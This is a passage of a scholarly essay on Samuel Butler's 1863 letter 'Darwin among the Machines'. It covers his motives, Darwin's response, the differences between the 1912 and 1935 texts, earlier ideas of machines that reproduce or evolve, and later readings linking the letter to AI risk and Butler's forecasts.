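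The bishop had argued by analogy that nature contains puzzles and apparent injustices much like those in Christian teaching, so a person who believes that God made nature has no good reason to reject scripture for its difficulties. The Erewhonian professor reasons similarly. Machines resemble animals in many respects, so he expects them to resemble animals in others, including consciousness. If this kind of reasoning can be used to show that steam engines will rule the world, it is a poor foundation for a religion.

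Butler had kept the target to himself for several reasons. The book already carried as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and he dared not add "another half ounce". An explanation would also have made the argument less plausible and less funny. And he thought a puzzle made people think for themselves, as when advertisers printed "Where is Eliza?" and left the public to wonder who Eliza was.

All this concerns the novel. The only motive Butler claimed for the 1863 letter was amusement. He did not say that he had the bishop in mind when he wrote it, and Kerrigan concludes that Butler added the satirical purpose only when he was looking for material for *Erewhon*.

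Butler had good reason to deny any serious meaning, since he was writing to Darwin, whom he admired, about a book that seemed to mock him. The sillier he made the machines sound, the less they could offend. He called the *Origin* a book for which he could never be sufficiently grateful, and said he would be "shocked" to have laughed at it. He repeated the denial publicly in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, dated 9 June 1872. There is no reason to doubt that he had meant Darwin no disrespect, since he had defended him angrily in *The Press*. But "without a particle of serious meaning" is a sweeping phrase, and he might have put it less strongly to somebody else.

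### Whether Darwin took offence

The surviving letters contain no sign that Darwin was offended. Osborne writes that "Darwin was offended" in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, a short entry on a Dickinson College history website that cites George Dyson's 1997 book about Butler's idea.

Butler had asked Darwin not to answer his letter of 11 May, but Darwin replied that he had already sent for *Erewhon* and invited Butler to Down, his house in Kent. Butler went there on 19 May with the sculptor Thomas Woolner and Woolner's wife, Alice. The date comes from Emma Darwin's diary, which the Project's editors cite in a note to *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*. In that letter Butler thanks the Darwins for the visit, says he will always keep "a most agreeable recollection" of it, and tells Darwin that the new preface will make clear that he "intended no villainy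 by the machines".

Most of the letter is about dogs. Butler had given Darwin some drawings by Arthur May, who was eighteen, and Darwin had paid two guineas for them. Butler was embarrassed, because May had not expected money, but he could not bring himself to take two guineas "out of a boy's mouth". Darwin used May's pictures of a hostile dog and an affectionate one in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*, published later that year.

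The two men stayed on good terms for some time. In April 1873, in a letter that Jones printed, Darwin told Butler that he had read all of Butler's next book, *The Fair Haven*, with great interest. Darwin's reply of May 1872 is lost, so nobody knows what he thought of the machine chapters, and he may have been politer than he felt. But he had known about "Darwin among the Machines" since 1863, and he wrote warmly to Butler in 1865 and had him to stay or to lunch at Down in 1872. Their later quarrel, which became public in 1880, was about a biography of Darwin's grandfather Erasmus and did not involve machines, though a writer who knew of the quarrel could easily have assumed that it did.

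Darwin also kept a copy of the letter. Cambridge University Library, which holds his papers, lists it as DAR 226.1: 130, a printed item from *The Press*, dated 13 June 1863, pages 1 and 2. The letter appeared on those pages, which are two sides of one leaf and would have been easy to tear out and post.

Darwin Online's file under the same number shows pages 42 to 46 of Festing Jones's edition of the *Note-Books*, where the letter appears in *The Germs of Erewhon and of Life and Habit*. Darwin cannot have owned that edition, because he died in 1882 and Jones first published it in 1912. The library's description points to the original newspaper, and the website evidently took the text from the book. The Darwins had sent a copy to Hooker in December 1863, so either Hooker returned it or they had another.

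### The account of 1880

In *Unconscious Memory* Butler gave the idea a more philosophical origin, writing that he had wanted to know where Darwin's first forms of life came from. The passage, which Kerrigan quotes at length, starts with a kitten that thinks a shoelace is alive because the tag jumps about.

Butler says a clockwork mouse that runs a few yards will fool even a grown cat. A mouse that could stop, start again without being wound and appear to wash its face might fool a person too. He suggests that perhaps people call a thing alive when its machinery is too complicated for them to follow. If so, people may be machines themselves, and other machines may one day become complicated enough to be called alive.

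Butler did not claim to have believed this. He wrote that he had to start with some hypothesis, "no matter how much one distrusts it", and chose to treat man as a mechanism because that seemed the easiest way into the problem. From this he inferred that machines might come to life, and he wrote the first sketch "in 1862 or 1863". The idea gave him plenty of amusement, but he knew he would have to give it up sooner or later.

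Very little of this reasoning is in the letter. Cellarius does not suggest that people are machines, and he says of the origin of life only that the vegetable kingdom developed from the mineral. Butler also says that he dropped the idea "at once" in favour of the limbs, but he cannot have done so, since he published an enlarged version of it in 1865.

By 1880 Butler had his own theory to defend, and the idea of machines as limbs had led him to it. If people deliberately make limbs outside their bodies, perhaps living things also deliberately made the limbs they are born with. In *Life and Habit* (1878) Butler argued that heredity is a form of memory. An unborn child, in Kerrigan's summary, builds its limbs as purposefully as an artisan makes a tool, using knowledge its ancestors acquired. Having reached this position, Butler would naturally have remembered his early newspaper pieces as steps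 towards it.

Kerrigan nevertheless accepts the core of the account and reads the letter as a light-hearted thought experiment. He finds some support in a note in which Butler recalled writing in New Zealand that all things are like either a piece of string or a knife, because they hold things together or keep them apart. Butler added that a knife has some string in it, since it brings potatoes into a man's stomach. He had destroyed the old notebook, so this is another late recollection. But like the 1880 account, it describes a young man who enjoyed blurring the lines between classes of things, and the letter on machines certainly blurs them.

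### How serious was the letter?

The strongest evidence that Butler was joking is in the letter itself. He offers his hints "with the profoundest diffidence" and then predicts the end of human supremacy. He imagines machines ruling the earth but says that steam engines courting one another are beyond his "feeble and imperfect imagination". He ends by giving the subject to the Philosophical Society and putting off his own work on it, which a man who really expected a war with the machines would hardly have done.

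The pseudonym proves much less. Correspondents commonly used one, and Butler had hidden behind "A.M." when he was entirely in earnest.

Eight months later, Butler treated the subject in comic verse. A team of English cricketers played in Christchurch in February 1864, and he sent *The Press* a mock-Shakespearean account of the match. Canterbury scores "a paltry thirty runs", after which a speaker called Horatio prophesies that bowlers in London will one day bowl to batsmen in Christchurch. The batsmen will take their runs in flying baskets that go round the world in ten seconds, and everybody will watch in mirrors hung between the stars. His friend says, "Thou must be drunk, Horatio", and Horatio agrees.

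Horatio's future is as extravagant as the letter's, but cheerful, with machinery bringing the colonists closer to home. Butler can hardly have thought at the time that people ought to destroy every machine. Yet the poem also shows that he could make a fair guess while joking, since people in both hemispheres now watch the same cricket match by satellite.

The literary scholar Herbert Sussman considered whether the letter belonged with the anti-machine propaganda of the mid-Victorian period. Kerrigan rejects this because he finds nothing in the rest of Butler's work to suggest that Butler was hostile to machines. He prefers the view of the critic Basil Willey, who thought Butler was playing an intellectual game, seeing how high he could build a "card-castle of ideas" before it fell. Kerrigan's position is more convincing. The Erewhonian professor does fear machines, but Butler told Darwin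 that he had made the professor plausible to show how far plausibility could mislead. In "Lucubratio Ebria", where he argued more seriously, Butler wrote that the plough, the ship and the printing press had made people what they are.

According to one account, Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, thought that only the closing call to destroy the machines in Butler's letter was not meant seriously. This reading is sensible, because a writer can make fun of a remedy and still mean his description of the problem. But it probably overstates how firmly Butler believed the forecast. In 1872 Butler called the theory that machines would supplant humanity absurd, and in 1880 he called it a hypothesis that he distrusted. He had different reasons for playing it down each time, but he did not say on either occasion that he had believed it.

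Butler kept working on the joke for nine years, which suggests that it had a point. He continued partly because he still found it funny. He admitted in *Unconscious Memory* that he had given the view of machines as limbs less room in *Erewhon* partly because there was "more amusement in the other view". But he also kept adding to the argument that machines were rivals, especially on consciousness and reproduction, where the letter had been weakest. He was evidently interested in how machines are related to living things, whether or not he expected machines to take over. He preferred the answer he gave in "Lucubratio Ebria". In 1880 he remembered that second article as a good deal worse than the first, but said that he had believed more in its views.

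## The letter's recovery and its readers, 1902 to 2026

Butler died in June 1902, ten months after dating the preface in which he called the letter the first part of *Erewhon* he had written. The preface gave the letter's title and signature and the date of the newspaper. Primrose's summary in *Butler and Mesopotamia* mentions a missing copy only for the second article, so Butler had probably kept a copy of the first. Unlike the Dialogue, which Miss Colborne-Veel rediscovered, "Darwin among the Machines" did not have to be rediscovered, but a reader in 1902 still needed a file of a Christchurch newspaper from 1863 to read it.

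### Reprints and copies

Festing Jones reprinted the letter in 1912 in his edition of the *Note-Books*, which Fifield published in London and Kennerley in New York. Streatfeild reprinted it in 1914 in *Canterbury Pieces*. In his headnote, he refers readers to Jones for more about the letter's connection with *Erewhon*. The headnote is included in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, an online edition from NZETC at a Wellington university. Streatfeild's volume also contained Butler's account of his first year in the colony, so readers could now compare the letter's treatment of machines with Butler's descriptions of bullocks and sheep.

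Many later copies seem to come from Jones's edition. He printed a heading in square brackets that gave the newspaper, the town and the date, and a German journal of media studies kept this heading when it reprinted the letter in 2018. Some copies are incomplete. Darwin Online's file stops at page 46 of Jones's edition, just before the footnote about the tobacco pipe that "see note" in the text refers to.

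A passage Butler wrote for *Erewhon* circulates online under the letter's title and date. In it, machines rule people "with a rod of iron" but do not eat them. In the letter, the machines' rule is "beneficent", so anyone who knows only the misattributed passage will think Cellarius grimmer than he was.

Jones's text also needs checking, because he edited freely. He merged some of Butler's private notes, changed their wording and added words to bridge gaps. He had less excuse to alter a letter that was already in print, but another version of the letter raises the question of whether he did.

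### The shorter text of 1935

*The Press* reprinted the letter on 5 December 1935, the day after the centenary of Butler's birth. The introduction called it the most notable of his contributions to the paper. The reprint differs from Jones's version in more than twenty places and lacks a passage of just over 300 words.

The gap comes immediately after Butler asks what creature will succeed humanity. The missing text includes his answer and his description of the machines' self-acting power, their freedom from sin and sorrow, and the "patient slaves" who will feed them. *Babbage Meets Darwin* cites the letter by the newspaper's own page numbers, so some of the differences can be checked against the 1863 printing.

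| Jones's *Note-Books* | *The Press*, 1935 | Quotation from the 1863 page |
|---|---|---|
| "mechanical appliances" | "mechanical contrivances" | None |
| "find it impossible to refrain from asking" | "refrain from asking" | None |
| "creating our own successors" | Missing | Agrees with Jones (page 1) |
| "probably better off" | "constantly better off" | Agrees with Jones (page 1) |
| "reproductive organs of the machines" | "reproductive organs of the animals" | Agrees with Jones (page 2) |
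| "the parent of machines" | "the parents of machinery" | Agrees with Jones (page 2) |

The newspaper ought to have had the better text, since its staff could copy from their own files. Butler is very unlikely to have enlarged the letter after 1863 and left Jones the longer version. The page numbers place the "successors" passage on the front page of the 1863 issue and the passage about reproductive organs on the next, and someone copying from Jones would not have known where the newspaper's page ended.

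The 1935 text also has telltale gaps. It refers to the state of things "which we have been above attempting to describe", but the description is missing, and it includes "see note" without a note. In this version's second paragraph, Butler promises not to ask where the progress of machinery will end, then asks exactly that in the next sentence.

A smaller clue is the word "contrivances" in the opening sentence of the 1935 text, where Jones has "all sorts of mechanical appliances". Jones has "all sorts of ingenious contrivances" in the passage missing from the reprint, so whoever prepared the 1935 text may have read the whole letter and carried the word from one phrase to the other. This would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

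Papers Past produced its searchable text of the reprint by computer, which explains the broken words. But a scanning error is unlikely to have removed 300 words of complete sentences, so somebody at the newspaper probably cut them, perhaps for space, and somebody copied the rest carelessly. Jones's version is more reliable, and *Canterbury Pieces* agrees with it on all these points. It may still differ slightly from the 1863 newspaper, since *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes only some of the letter. Readers can check for differences using the images of the 1863 page on Papers Past or Darwin's own copy of Butler's letter in Cambridge.

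### Machines that reproduce

According to the 1935 introduction, Butler put forward the ideas of *Erewhon* "for the first time" in the letter. This is correct if it refers only to Butler's own work. Later readers have made the larger claim that nobody before him had suggested that machines might replace people. That claim conflates the ideas that machines might reproduce, evolve and rule people. These ideas have different histories, and a machine might reproduce without evolving, or evolve without ruling anyone.

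In the best-known early story about machine reproduction, which is probably false, the philosopher René Descartes tells Queen Christina of Sweden that animals are machines, and she replies that she has never seen her watch give birth to baby watches. *Animals and Machines*, an earlier chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, traces the anecdote only to 1924, when the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset told it. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle had already made the same joke in 1683. He wrote that two dog-machines put together may produce a third, whereas two watches can lie side by side all their lives without producing another.

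Fontenelle thought the idea of machines reproducing was absurd. Denis Diderot was more willing to entertain it in 1769, when he imagined a harpsichord that could feel, feed itself and produce young. He was trying to explain how a sentient animal could develop from a germ.

William Paley went furthest, in Natural Theology. He supposed that the watch found on the heath contained a mould, or a set of lathes and files, with which it made another watch. He argued that this would not remove the need for a watchmaker, because somebody must have designed the first watch in the series. But he allowed that if each earlier watch needed a little less design than the one after it, going back far enough might remove the difficulty of explaining the design. Paley did not pursue the idea, because every watch in his example made an exact copy of itself. Butler's history of machinery, in which the forms get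 simpler all the way back to the lever, is the kind of series Paley had set aside.

In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler proposed to build machines that would make further machines, and also the moulds for casting their parts. His book *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men* promised a life without work, supported by wind, waves, tides and sunlight, and he expected the machines to remain servants. According to the *Afterword* (2024) to Taylor and Dorin's history, he based his accounts on a tenfold increase every year. At that rate one machine would become a billion after nine years, roughly one for every person then alive. Etzler did not explain how a machine could contain a mould of itself, though a group of machines with different moulds might make one another's parts.

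So someone had written about machines that reproduce at least thirty years before Butler did, even if Diderot's harpsichord and Paley's watch do not count.

### Machines that evolve, and machines that rule

Erasmus Darwin believed that living things had developed from earlier forms. He also designed a device for copying handwriting and drew up plans for a mechanical bird driven by compressed air. Taylor and Dorin looked for evidence that he had combined these interests and thought of evolving machines, but found none.

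Asa Gray came closer in 1860, in his article explaining the *Origin*. He described a "primordial boat" that developed into the scow, the skiff and the sloop while the forms in between went out of use. *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls this perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology. Butler was therefore not the first to apply Darwin to machinery either, though he devoted a whole letter to the idea. Gray gave it one passage and did not suggest that boats might threaten their sailors.

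The fear that people might make their own successors is older than Gray's article. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), published forty-five years before Butler's letter, Victor Frankenstein starts to make a mate for his creature but stops because the pair might have children. He imagines "a race of devils" that could threaten humanity's existence. But Frankenstein's creature is flesh, and its descendants would multiply as people do, without needing to evolve.

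At least one earlier text hinted at a similar future for actual machines. In 1847 an American magazine, *The Primitive Expounder*, discussed a new calculating machine operated by a crank. The writer wondered whether such machines might one day find a way to remedy their own defects and then produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". This raised the possibility that machines would surpass humans in thought, which Butler's letter does not clearly predict, but the writer did not suggest that they would rule humans.

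Butler has a good claim to be the first known writer to join the three ideas and apply them to machines. Taylor and Dorin roughly agree, presenting the letter as the first of three extended treatments of evolving, self-reproducing machines in the twenty years after the *Origin*, followed by those of Alfred Marshall and George Eliot. Earlier examples may still be undiscovered, since Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and had not come across Etzler when their book first appeared in 2020.

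*When Victorian Locomotives Came to Life* (Taylor, 2026) describes two forgotten novels by a writer who used the name W. Grove. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888), an engineer builds a locomotive that can gather its own fuel and water, and it begins to resist interference. In *The Wreck of a World* (1890), locomotives gain the ability to reproduce. Their descendants leave the rails, cross the land and eventually the sea, and human civilisation collapses. Taylor credits Butler with raising the possibility of machines that reproduce and evolve, and Grove with turning it into a long story, but offers no evidence that Grove had read Butler.

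Butler was quick to suspect borrowing. He believed that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon* for her 1879 essay about a planet of unconscious machines, a suspicion his friend Eliza Savage may have suggested to him. Eliot knew the *Origin* and knew people who were arguing about whether animals were automata, so she could have reached the subject without him. Taylor and Dorin leave open whether she borrowed from Butler, which seems right.

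### From *Erewhon* to artificial intelligence

For a long time, readers interested in Butler's ideas about machines turned to his novel *Erewhon*. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience that intelligent machines would probably take control at some stage, and he cited the novel for the idea but did not mention the letter. E. M. Forster, in an essay on *Erewhon* collected the same year, admired how Butler wrote, a subject to which few later readers have paid so much attention. He called Butler "a master of the oblique" who mixed the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart.

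The fictional history in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) includes a "Butlerian Jihad" against thinking machines. Many readers take the name as a reference to Samuel Butler. If they are right, Herbert used the war from the end of Butler's argument but left out the idea that machines would be kind masters.

Lewis Mumford discussed the letter itself in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. According to Joost Rekveld, a Dutch artist who found the letter through Mumford and posted a copy of Butler's text online, Mumford thought that only the call to destroy the machines was not serious. That reading, which still takes seriously Butler's prediction of tame human beings, suited Mumford's larger subject of how organised technology turns people into parts of a system.

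Rekveld thought the letter was the earliest text he knew of in which people build their own evolutionary successors. He reasonably objected that evolution has no summit, so it is unclear that people hold the "supremacy" that machines are supposed to inherit. He argued that ants and plankton do better by weight. He also joked that humans evolved to serve their cats, which resembles Butler's own remark that his sheep were the real masters of his farm.

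The letter owes much of its present fame to the American historian of science George Dyson, who named a book after it, *Darwin among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence* (1997). Dyson was interested in computer networks and thought that connected machines might develop one or more minds that nobody had designed and that people might not recognise. This idea is closer to the "city or society" of machines in *Erewhon* than to the single watches and engines of the letter. Dyson kept Butler's account of evolution but not his call for war on the machines, and although he sided with nature, he suspected that nature favoured the machines.

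After that, people often met the letter through Dyson. A writer on the technology blog Rough Type, who dated the letter to 1865, had known it mainly from Dyson's quotations. On reading it in full, he or she found that it resembled new warnings about servitude to intelligent machines. Osborne's short entry, which cites three pages of Dyson, gives Butler's age as twenty-eight and changes "among" to "amongst". These errors are trivial, but they show how easily people could know of the letter without knowing its text well.

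Other readers have added ideas that Butler did not have in 1863. Urbanomic's publisher's note *Samuel Butler* says he concluded that the next step in evolution would be "Artificial Intelligence", but in the letter he wrote only of self-acting power.

The letter circulated again in January 2025, after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shared it on social media. *Ars Technica* then published an article about it, which Slashdot excerpted in *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. According to the excerpt, Butler suggested that machines could evolve consciousness and later publicly embraced his position. The suggestion about consciousness comes from *Erewhon* rather than the letter. The second claim is misleading, because Butler acknowledged writing the letter but told Darwin that its theory was absurd.

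A headline about doom fits the letter's call to arms but leaves out its strangest idea, that the machines would be kind masters. Most modern warnings concern machines that would harm people.

Corbellini, writing in October 2026, is more selective. He hears an echo of Butler in Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies present AI. He rejects Butler's claim about evolution but keeps the argument about dependence, in which a servant takes on more work, the master gets used to it, and the two may exchange places without anyone deciding that they should. He thinks the real risk is that people will arrange their lives so that they can no longer do without the machines. He takes much of this from *Erewhon*, but dependence is also the part of the 1863 argument that needs the fewest assumptions about what machines are.

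Taylor and Dorin include Butler's prediction that the machines would be kindly masters, and add that the kindness might last only as long as the machines needed people. They also see in the letter "glimmerings" of the technological singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will profoundly change civilisation. Many writers on the singularity, though not all, expect this change to be sudden, whereas Butler expected people to become the inferior race "in the course of ages".

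### Butler's forecasts in 2026

Butler gave no dates for his forecasts, so nobody can say that any of them has failed for good. We can still ask whether events have moved toward them or away from them.

| What Butler expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines often become smaller as they develop | True of computers, false of ships |
| Watches may drive clocks to extinction | Both survive, though phones do much of their work |
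| Machines will regulate themselves more and more | True, and well beyond anything in the letter |
| Machines may develop reproductive organs | Machines do much of the making, but people supply and direct it |
| People will depend on machines | True |
| Machines will hold "the real supremacy" | Not so far |

Butler's forecast that machines would shrink was partly right, for a reason he partly saw. Phones are small because people have to carry them, and they hold far more computing power than machines that once filled a room. Cargo ships have grown because a big ship carries each container more cheaply, and the largest are nearly twice as long as the *Great Eastern*. Computing equipment has become both smaller and larger, since a phone often relies on a building full of machines elsewhere.

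Butler's best prediction was that machines would regulate themselves. In his day, a governor kept an engine at one speed. Now an autopilot holds an aircraft on course, and an AI program can work through a long task and correct its own mistakes. But this has not produced the growing army of attendants that Butler described. The *Great Eastern* needed a crew of about four hundred, many of them to feed the furnaces, while a container ship almost twice as long sails with about twenty-five people. The stokers whom Butler called slaves have largely disappeared because engineers found ways to run engines without them.

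Machines making machines is harder to judge. In 2018 Taylor and Dorin wrote that nobody had yet built the large mechanical self-reproducers of early fiction, but they pointed to computer viruses and manufactured bacteria, which copy themselves. A program reproduces much more easily than a steam engine because a computer can copy a file in moments. But the copy needs a computer to run on, and no machine yet mines the metal, makes the chips, builds the power station and assembles another like itself without people.

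Taylor and Dorin also said in 2018 that they knew of no serious scientific work on machines that design themselves. That is out of date, because engineers now use AI programs to write much of the code for later AI programs and to help with the research behind them. People still choose what to build, pay for it, put up the buildings and supply the electricity. Butler contradicted himself with the words "until" and "always", and the present arrangement fits "until" better because people have handed over part of the work.

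Butler's forecast that people would come to depend on machines is the easiest to confirm. Large cities rely on electric pumps for water and refrigerated transport for food, and most of their residents could not go back to wells and kitchen gardens. This dependence does not mean that machines rule, since people still decide where the water goes.

The comfort Butler took in the example of the horse has aged worst. When he wrote, horses pulled nearly all road traffic, and their usefulness seemed a fair guarantee that people would keep feeding them. Then engines replaced them. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell by nearly nine-tenths between 1915 and 1960, mostly because owners stopped breeding animals they no longer needed. People are in a stronger position than horses were, because they own the machines and can make laws about them.
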